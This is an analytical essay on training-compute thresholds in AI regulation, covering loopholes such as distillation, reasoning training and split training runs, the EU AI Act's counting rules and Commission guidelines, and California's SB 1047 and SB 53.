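Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold. Her main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best scores among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, did better than Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

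Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters as Meta's small model, but by the 6 × N × D formula it took only about five times as much compute to train, because Meta used about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. The two models came from different developers seven months apart, so the comparison shows that methods improved, not that one developer at one time could have cut its compute fivefold without losing capability. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about the purpose of a threshold, which they want to use only as a first filter.

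Hooker's other argument is harder to answer. She points out that the policies of the time hardly specified which operations count, and she cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, Executive Order 14110 set a stricter limit for models trained mostly on biological data, so reducing the share of that data from 51% to 49% would have moved a model to the general limit.

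### Fine-tuning and the 15% rule

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated the compute savings from four techniques that raise capability while adding little to the counted compute. They acknowledge that the experiments they drew on weren't designed to measure such savings, so the estimates are rough.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. A count that stops at pre-training excludes fine-tuning, and Executive Order 14110 did not say whether to include it. A developer could pre-train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, continue training it on general text with another 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and call the second stage fine-tuning. Training would then take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

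Pistillo and Villalobos want to catch this "disguised model retraining" without counting every small adjustment. Most fine-tuning adds very little compute, and by the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone. They therefore looked for the smallest amount of extra training that makes a detectable difference. In the Chinchilla data, they put the random variation in a model's error at about 1%, so they treated a 2% improvement as real. With the exponent of 0.15, that takes

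0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

times the compute, an increase of 14.4%. They rounded this up to 15% and proposed that US rules count fine-tuning only above that share, adding up all the instalments.

One weakness of the calculation is that the exponent in the Chinchilla formula applies only to the error above a fixed floor. For a model of Chinchilla's size, that floor makes up nearly nine-tenths of the total error, so reducing the total by 2% would take roughly three times the compute. The 15% line is therefore better understood as a convenient boundary between large and small adjustments than as the point where new abilities appear.

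A developer could also stay just under the limit. A model pre-trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuned with 14% more would have used 1.13 × 10^25 in total, but only the pre-training compute would count. This matters little if an operation used for fine-tuning achieves about as much as one used for pre-training, but that assumption doesn't hold for the models companies now sell.

### Reasoning training

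Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before answering. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had gone through this training. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. They estimate that the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. By the scaling law, 10% more pre-training would have reduced the removable error by only 1.4%. The extra training would not have counted under the 15% rule.

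The comparison calls for some caution because OpenAI had not published the compute figures, and Epoch AI could only make a best guess that o1 was based on GPT-4o. Part of the gain also comes from the extra compute o1-high uses when it answers. But a second example supports the same conclusion. R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 10% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 training steps, which took about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

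The saving in training compute can be large enough to matter for a legal limit. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as programming. In the article's simplified example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million and $2 million. This would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million and reduce the compute that counts toward the limit.

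Epoch AI expected this saving in compute to be temporary. Developers were scaling up reinforcement learning about tenfold every few months, so a stage that began at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training after two such increases. From then on, further reinforcement learning would noticeably raise any compute total that includes it.

Two papers differ on how much of the training compute should go to reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a scaling law to pre-training and reinforcement learning together and finds that the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% of total compute for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million, though both are tiny by commercial standards. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds in a theoretical model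 that the best share first rises with the budget and then falls, while pre-training always gets the largest share.

At least one commercial product is far outside both results. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, 85% of the compute for its programming model Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That is nearly six times as much compute as went into the base model. Cursor did not have to pay for the base model, which helps explain the proportions. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended not counting post-training compute, partly because the largest amount they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14% of pre-training compute.

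A count limited to pre-training would miss most of the compute used to train Composer 2.5. Its base model, Kimi K2.5, uses 32 billion parameters on each token, and Moonshot has reported about 30 trillion training tokens in total, which implies roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If that is 15% of the total compute, the finished model took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The base model would then be under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the finished model at about four times the threshold, though who must count which compute depends on the details of the Act.

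A rule that includes reinforcement learning still has to specify which of its operations count. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the work into generating attempts, updating the model and running the model that scores the attempts. Suppose a model generates ten attempts at each problem and is updated on one. For each parameter and each token of an answer, generating the ten attempts takes 20 operations and updating on one takes 6. Scoring all ten with a model of the same size takes another 20. A developer that counted only the updates would report 6 of the 46 operations, or 13%.

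A complete count would fix the reporting problem but still treat all operations as equally useful. Another option is a separate, lower limit for post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements, one of which would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. A lower limit would at least account for how much capability a small amount of post-training can add, but somebody would have to keep adjusting the ratio as methods change.

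### Learning from another model

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", usually a larger model. The outputs may be finished text or the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. A rule that counts only the student's training run leaves out the compute used to train and run the teacher.

In an invented example, a teacher model has 500 billion parameters, its student has 50 billion, and each is trained on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher supplies probabilities for every token the student sees.

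| Computation | FLOP |
| --- | --- |
| Training the student | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| Running the teacher on the student's training text | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | 4.5 × 10^25 |

The student's training run is under the EU threshold and accounts for only 7% of the total compute. Running the teacher alone crosses the threshold, because a model ten times the student's size needs more operations to process a token than the student needs to train on it. A developer can reduce this compute by having the teacher generate a smaller amount of synthetic text. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating such text took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, which Epoch AI considers an extreme case.

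Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model can save up to about tenfold in training compute. They drew on a mixed group of results:

- In one set of experiments, the best distilled language models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a saving of 2.5 times.
- MiniMA, distilled from a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, took 50 times less compute.
- In kickstarting, where a trained agent guides a new one that may go on to surpass it, the new agent matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps.
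- In reincarnation, which reuses earlier agents in reinforcement learning, savings were 10 to 15 times for matching the old agent but only 2 to 5 times for surpassing it.

Some of the other examples measure how much smaller the student model is, which matches the reduction in training compute only if the amount of training text stays the same. The range is very wide, and tenfold is a reasonable middle figure.

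Whether a developer wants to match an existing model or surpass it matters to the argument that staying under the limit is self-defeating. Matching a model can take much less compute, but someone must already have trained that model. In most cases, distillation reduces the compute needed to copy an existing capability. The teacher's developer may have crossed the limit and met its duties, while the student's developer gets much of the capability with none of the duties.

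One company could also train both the teacher and the student. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, which a developer trains above the threshold, never puts on the market and uses to produce a student below it. This could avoid the rules if the law doesn't cover models that stay inside the company or if officials don't check for them.

They propose that a regulator either cover every student model whose teacher was over the limit or divide the limit by ten for models that reuse others, which would make it 10^24 FLOP in the EU. Neither is easy to apply. Covering every student would bring in very small models that pose little danger, and a developer may not know how much of its training text came from other companies' models. The lower limit creates a new notch, because a developer that distilled would be covered at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, while one that didn't would be exempt at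 9 × 10^24. The rule would also have to set a minimum amount of reuse, since almost any large collection of recent web text contains some AI output.

### Growing a small model into a larger one

Model expansion starts with a trained model, adds new parameters and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which this saved between 20% and 76% of training compute. The method that saved 76% on an image model saved 39% and 60% on two language models, and other methods saved as little as 22%.

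A naive count of training compute might include only the last stage. If a developer spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP training a small model and 7 × 10^24 expanding it, each stage is under a limit of 10^25, but the total is 1.3 × 10^25. A rule that adds up the stages fully prevents this undercount.

Expanding an existing model saves compute even when the total includes the original model's training. A model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP in all may perform like one that would otherwise have needed 1.6 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU limit for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 to be more cautious. But all the compute in this case has been counted. The developer has found a more efficient way to train, and it is hard to see why a rule should treat it differently from a better architecture or cleaner data.

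### More computation at the time of use

A trained model can often perform better if it generates more reasoning before answering, or if it generates many answers and a program selects the best one. Both methods use compute at inference, after training has ended. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing training-compute thresholds and found that none attaches any obligation to inference.

Drawing mainly on an earlier analysis that Villalobos co-wrote, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can make up for about a hundredfold cut in training compute. For most tasks, the gains then level off. In mathematics and programming they continue, and 100,000 to a million times the normal inference compute can make up for a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold cut in training compute. A computer can often check answers in these fields, so a model that succeeds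 once in a thousand attempts is still useful.

Using more compute at run time to make up for less training can increase total compute. A model trained efficiently with 10^24 FLOP uses about 10^11 FLOP per token when it runs. One trained with 10^26 FLOP has about ten times as many parameters and uses about 10^12 FLOP per token. To match the larger model, the smaller one would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per token of final answer, or 10 to 100 times as much as the larger model uses. The extra compute would cancel the training savings after roughly 1 to 11 trillion answer tokens. Ten million customers who each received 10,000 tokens a day would reach that point in 10 to 110 days.

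A company selling a popular chatbot would therefore lose by making this trade just to avoid a rule. But the trade could make sense for someone who needs only a few very good answers. Answering a thousand difficult problems at 10,000 tokens each would take at most 10^21 FLOP of inference, a tiny fraction of the training compute saved. Rules on dangerous capabilities are partly aimed at such users, and a high price per answer would do little to stop them.

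The price of inference is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make inference about three times as efficient each year, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. At that rate, an answer that costs 27 times too much today would be affordable in three years. However, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* notes that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible, even though more inference is frequently more efficient than more reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve.

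To account for unusually high inference compute, Pistillo and Villalobos would convert it into its training equivalent and add it to the total. Their worked example raises inference from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP but mistakenly treats this as an increase of three orders of magnitude instead of four. The example works with 10^14, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then count as 10^26.

A developer could not make this calculation before training, because customers often decide how long a model works on a problem. The same model might be under the limit for one customer and over it for another. If the weights are public, the developer won't know when the model goes over. Pistillo and Villalobos also concede that tracking would be difficult for mathematics and programming, where hundreds of existing models could qualify.

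Access to tools such as web search or a programming environment can also make a model much more useful without adding to its training compute. Hooker gives the example of loading whole books into a model's context window, which can make the training total irrelevant if the books contain the sensitive knowledge.

### Better methods lower the compute needed

Even a developer that uses none of these techniques deliberately will need less compute over time for the same capability. The nine-month doubling mentioned earlier is about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of about 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 60 times a year by tracking the model that reached each level of ability with the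 least compute.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, it falls tenfold in two and a half years. At a factor of 10 a year, the same drop takes one year, and at 60, about seven months. Estimates of this rate vary widely because developers publish little about their compute and benchmarks go out of date quickly. Epoch AI warns that published estimates don't fully capture improvements in post-training.

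Heim and Koessler distinguished gains in training efficiency from active circumvention. Newer research makes that distinction less clear. Epoch AI thinks much of the gain may come from better data, including synthetic text and distillation, so some of the apparent efficiency gain may come from compute that another developer used for a teacher model.

As methods improve, a company that stays at 10^25 FLOP can build a stronger model every year, but a rival with the same methods and ten times the compute will normally build a better one. A rule meant to cover the most advanced models of the day can therefore keep its threshold for longer than one meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger.

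### Training across many sites

Executive Order 14110's limit on computing clusters, 10^20 FLOP/s, applied to each data centre separately, so a developer could stay under it by splitting a training run across sites. Suppose a developer uses 20,000 H100s at each of four sites. Each site has a peak of 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is under the limit. Together, at 40% of their peak, the sites could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 18 days. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* made the same point in 2024 about proposals to require data centres to identify customers who used more than a set amount of a facility's compute.

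The run still totals 10^26 FLOP, because each of the four sites contributes 2.5 × 10^25. If slow connections between the sites make training 20% less efficient, the developer needs 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP to train the same model. Splitting the run then moves the developer further over a limit on training compute.

Splitting a training run among several cloud providers makes its total compute harder for outsiders to check. A provider can check a run that takes place entirely on its own chips, but if four providers shared a run equally, each would see only a quarter of it. Hooker doubts that anyone could trace a run across hardware belonging to many participants. An honest developer would still know the total and have to report it.

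A product made from several separately trained models is a harder case. Four models of 8 × 10^24 FLOP each are all under the EU threshold, but they total 3.2 × 10^25. Combining their answers may give better results than any of them alone. Hooker found no guidance on whether to count the models separately or together. Four similar models would probably be much weaker than one model trained with the whole amount, so the argument that staying under the threshold is self-defeating still applies. Four models that each handle a different kind of task might lose much less capability.

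### Where the 2024 claim holds

Heim and Koessler were right about a developer that trains less or spreads the same run over several sites. They were also right about expansion, provided that the rule adds up the compute used in all the stages. The remaining saving, at most about fourfold, is ordinary technical progress.

Their argument holds only partly for reasoning training. They expected post-training to improve models, but not enough to match models trained with orders of magnitude more compute. They suggested that regulators might add a safety margin of about tenfold, which is about as large as the tenfold saving Epoch AI estimated. Their forecast has so far held up better than their advice to count only pre-training, because that count now leaves out much of the training of some models.

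A model can stay under a training-compute limit without losing capability if it is distilled from a teacher whose training compute the rule doesn't count, or if it can use a lot of compute at inference and only a few such answers are needed. The operations still happen, but in the teacher's training run or on a customer's computer, so the developer's own total doesn't include them.

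## How does the EU AI Act count training compute?

The EU AI Act counts compute from more of a model's training than just the pre-training run, which is what Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count in 2024. Article 51 puts extra duties on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, if they have "systemic risk". A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such capabilities are hard to judge before a model exists, so the Act presumes that any model with a cumulative training compute above 10^25 FLOP has them.

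### Presumption and designation

Under the Act, a model's provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that the model is an exception.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider making such a challenge has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts of them. The provider can't rely on safety measures, because a model with good safeguards still has the same capabilities. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

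The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Another criterion is the model's impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

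Both powers weaken the reason to trim a training run. In the earlier invented example, a developer avoided €3 million of duties by staying at 10^25 FLOP. Suppose now that the Commission designates a model just under the line with probability p, and accepts a challenge from a model just over it with probability q. Trimming then pays only if

V(x) − V(T) < (1 − p − q) × B

With p at 20% and q at 30%, the expected saving falls from €3 million to €1.5 million, and the break-even plan falls from 1.15 × 10^25 to 1.075 × 10^25 FLOP. A hard cutoff is the case where p and q are both zero. In practice, p should be highest for a model that kept its capability through methods the count leaves out, because its benchmark results would still reveal that capability.

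Staying below 10^25 FLOP still delays the extra duties. A model has them as soon as it crosses that threshold, even if its provider never notifies anyone, whereas a designated model has them only once the Commission informs its provider.

The standard for a challenge also changes over time, because the Commission does not tie "the most advanced models" to a fixed level of ability. It also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. A provider with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore probably has a better case in late 2026 than it would have had in 2024.

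The increase in obligations at 10^25 FLOP is larger for developers of open models. The Act exempts them from some documentation duties and, if they are outside the EU, from appointing a representative there, but they lose these exemptions if their model has systemic risk.

### The lower line at 10^23

The Commission's guidelines also test whether a model is general-purpose at all, using training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The consultation paper set the compute threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that some of its reference models were academic projects that the Act was not meant to cover.

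The Commission considers this threshold typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a lot of data, but a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, because training it on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens.

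The European Commission calls its 10^23 FLOP test for general-purpose models "indicative" and allows exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model counts even if it was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

### What goes into the total

For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it lists some exclusions.

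| Computation | Counts toward 10^25? |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
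| Training a reward model, which scores attempts in reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests, and experiments that only teach the developer's staff something | No |

Counting earlier weights settles the case of model expansion, since both stages go into the total.

The Commission treats distillation more generously. Before its guidelines came out, Pistillo and Villalobos thought it unclear whether the Act covered a student whose teacher was itself below the threshold. The guidelines exclude the teacher's training compute, however large, and count only the compute the teacher uses for the student. The student in the earlier example would be over the threshold at 1.95 × 10^25 FLOP, because the teacher processed all of the student's training text. But if the teacher's only work were writing one trillion tokens of private text, that would add about 10^24 FLOP to the student's own 4.5 × 10^24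 and leave the student well under the threshold.

A company may have separate obligations for a teacher model even if it never sells that model. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service it provides to others. Using a teacher to train a commercial student model arguably qualifies, though the Commission's guidelines do not give this example.

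The exclusion for public data exists because nobody can reliably tell public synthetic text from other public text. Under the exclusion, a developer that published its synthetic data would apparently no longer have to count the compute that produced it. Few developers are likely to do this just to lower their total, because competitors could then train on the data too.

In reinforcement learning, the compute used to generate attempts and update the model clearly counts toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The compute used to score the attempts probably counts too, because the Commission excludes training a reward model but does not mention running one.

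The guidelines add up the training compute of models whose weights a developer merges, but they do not cover separately trained models when the developer combines only their answers.

For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Compute used to generate synthetic data therefore counts toward the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^23 one.

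### Estimating the total

Providers may use any method of estimation, and the Commission describes two. One is the formula 6 × N × D. The other starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s and U is the share of that peak they reach. The AI Act counts every operation equally, whatever the bit length of the numbers, while the chip rules multiply by bit length. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training therefore doesn't lower a developer's count under the Act.

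The estimate should be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. For example, an H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If 10,000 of them run for 30 days at 40% of that peak, they perform 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, but at 35% they perform 9.0 × 10^24. A small, honest difference in estimated utilisation can therefore put the total above or below the 10^25 threshold at which the provider has to notify.

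The 30% margin makes a reported figure just below the threshold hard to interpret, though it does not raise the threshold. A provider that reports 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could have used as much as 10^25 and still be within the margin. Providers must document their assumptions, and those that expect to stay below the threshold must keep tracking their compute.

The formula can also undercount the compute used to train on long texts. The European Commission considers it suitable when a model's parameters far outnumber a twelfth of the tokens in its input, which is true of practically every commercial language model. But the scaling-law paper the Commission cites, by Kaplan and colleagues, compares that twelfth with the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token and is usually in the thousands. If a model with a width of 8,000 trains on inputs of 96,000 tokens, the formula omits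 about as much arithmetic as it includes. Developers have mostly used such long inputs for a small part of training, so the error is probably small for most models, but reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning could increase it.

### When another company changes the model

Once pre-training begins, all work on a model by the provider or on its behalf counts as part of the same model. The provider can't restart the compute count by calling a later stage a new model.

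A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than one third of the original training compute as an indicator of such a change. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means training on roughly five trillion more. The Commission said in 2025 that few modifications were likely to be that large.

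In the following invented case, company A trains and releases a model, then trains it further, and an unrelated company B modifies the result. All of the compute goes into parameter updates.

| Step | FLOP added | Running total | Responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's pre-training | 8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | A is the provider and has the ordinary duties |
| A's later training | 1 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | Still A's model, with no presumption of systemic risk |
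| B's modification | 2.9 × 10^24 | 1.19 × 10^25 | B is just under one third (3 × 10^24), so it is probably not a provider |

The finished model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but neither company has to notify the Commission, because A's total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP and B has no duties as a provider. A would have had to notify if it had done the last stage itself or paid B to do it. If B had used 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have become the provider of a model with a total of 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP, since the compute used to produce the weights it started from also counts.

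More companies could widen the gap. If C then modified B's model and D modified C's, each using just under a third of the compute used so far, the last model would have taken about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total. The guidelines do not specify whether the "original model" is A's or the latest version, or whether several modifications by one company count together.

The result can also depend on which count applies. Suppose A's later stage was reinforcement learning, and only 0.2 × 10^24 of its 10^24 FLOP directly updated parameters. On the narrow count, A's model took 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of that is 2.7 × 10^24, so B's modification would be over the limit. Whether generating attempts contributes "directly" to the updates is debatable.

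If B could neither learn nor estimate A's training compute, B's limit would be one third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is the limit for a base model without systemic risk. That is about 90 times lower than the limit B would otherwise have, so B has a strong reason to find out A's training compute.

The Commission could close the gap in this example without changing any number. The one-third threshold is only an indicator, and officials could decide that B changed the model significantly with less compute. B might also become the provider if A had clearly excluded the EU market and B built the model into a product for sale there. A separate study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, proposes judging modified models by how their behaviour changes.

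The one-third rule gives a clearer result for Cursor's Composer 2.5. On the earlier estimates, Cursor added about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to the base model, or 17 times the limit of 2 × 10^24. If Composer counts as a general-purpose model and is available in the EU, Cursor is its provider and the total of 4 × 10^25 FLOP triggers the presumption.

### The Joint Research Centre study

The Joint Research Centre also commissioned a study of the threshold itself, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025). It recommends using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing its value regularly. It advises against tying the threshold to a fixed level of ability, which becomes harder to track as algorithms improve.

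Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on which of those aims it is meant to serve. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, so the threshold then matched the study's aim. Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found that the compute used for leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year. After two more years at that rate, the equivalent threshold would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator that wanted to keep covering a fixed level of ability would instead have to lower the threshold.

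The Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, which favours raising the compute threshold. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. If it doesn't, ordinary models will increasingly exceed the threshold, and their providers will have to argue case by case that they should not be covered.

Erben and colleagues also ask when a developer can know that it will cross the threshold. They propose that developers give notice when they commit resources to pre-training, and they want a clearer standard for how certain a developer must be that it will cross. The Commission likewise expects developers to estimate their training compute before the main run starts.

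This works less well for later stages, which a developer may extend because the results are still improving. In the hardware example, 10,000 H100s at 40% of their peak add 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day. A developer that had used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and decided to add 2 × 10^24 more would finish in six days, before the two-week limit for notice, although the Act also requires notice "without delay".

Erben and colleagues distinguish verifying a declared total from checking that no training run has gone undeclared. They discuss comparing the two methods of estimation, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP based on its model's size and training data. At 40% of peak, that takes 6.3 million H100 hours. If its cloud bills show 9 million hours, the chips may have run at only 28% of peak, or they may have run at 40% and the developer left out nearly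 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Officials could ask about the discrepancy, but they would need training records to explain it.

The study recommends counting all compute that directly updates a deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. This is a change from Heim's own 2024 advice. According to the study, its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, and DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training.

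### The position in late 2026

The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that trains to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and reports it honestly breaks no rule, but one that conceals a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP risks a fine far larger than the €3 million that the duties cost in the invented example.

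Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission applies this deadline to the model's whole lifecycle. Later training by the same provider does not create a new model, so a company could apparently keep improving an old model and keep the later deadline. The broad definition that stops developers from splitting a training run therefore also gives them a reason to keep building on old models.

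The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change Articles 51 to 55, so the Act's threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not those for general-purpose models. It also gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of most AI systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. It did not apply that group test to training compute, so a sister company's modification still counts toward the provider's total only if the sister company acted on the provider's behalf.

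The Commission can amend or withdraw its guidelines at any time, and they do not bind providers or courts. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of what counts toward the total. Technical standards may eventually settle some details, but according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

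It is not clear whether the Commission has designated a model below the threshold or ruled on a provider's challenge. Enforcement news in the autumn was about other matters. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement, and in November *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Designation depends heavily on resources because providers notify the Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP, but officials have to find and assess models below it themselves.

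## How do US state laws combine compute with revenue?

US state laws combine training compute with a sum of money, whereas the EU AI Act's presumption that a model has systemic risk doesn't depend on the developer's income. California's legislature first used the cost of training, in a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. California and three other states have since enacted laws that use the developer's revenue instead.

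### SB 1047 and the cost of training

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test the largest models for safety before release and made developers liable for severe harm. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered fine-tuned versions of these models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, argued that the dollar figures would exempt most smaller start-ups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

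The cost test would also have exempted some runs above 10^26. At the $2 per chip-hour that Clark assumed, a run of 10^26 operations on H100s costs about $70 million. Since a model had to meet both conditions, the real limit was the higher of two numbers:

max(10^26, $100 million ÷ p)

where p is the price of one operation. Each time computing halves in price, the second number doubles.

| Price of one H100-hour of computing | Bill covers training above | Bill covers fine-tuning from about |
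| --- | --- | --- |
| $4 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| $2 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| $1 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| $0.50 | 5.7 × 10^26 | 5.7 × 10^25 |

The bill would have let a state agency change the compute thresholds from 2027. But the agency could not have stopped the effective compute limit from rising, even as better algorithms made each operation more useful, because a cheap model would still have fallen below the cost threshold.

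Like the 2022 chip rule, SB 1047 also applied only when two conditions were both met, so missing either one was enough to avoid it. A run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations would have cost about $112 million at $2 per chip-hour. By doing enough of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is faster, the developer could have cut that cost by 11%, to just under the $100 million threshold, and avoided the law without reducing the number of operations.

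Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that a key question was whether to base regulation on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. He thought that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. In a passage quoted by The Hill, he said smaller, specialised models might turn out "equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

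So he thought the bill covered both too little and too much. The complaint that it covered too little looks stronger now, because distillation and reasoning training can make a model more capable while its compute total stays modest. The cost test could only make that problem worse, because it was meant to exclude cheap models.

### What SB 53 counts

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. This suggests he objected less to the threshold than to the duties attached to it. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill sets no particular standards for what they disclose. The legislature also conceded part of Newsom's point by finding that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future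 and that more legislation may then be necessary.

California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (full text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Because integer operations count, a developer can't lower its total by changing the type of number it trains with. A foundation model must have broad training data, general output and many possible uses, so a model built only for biology falls outside the law however much compute its training used.

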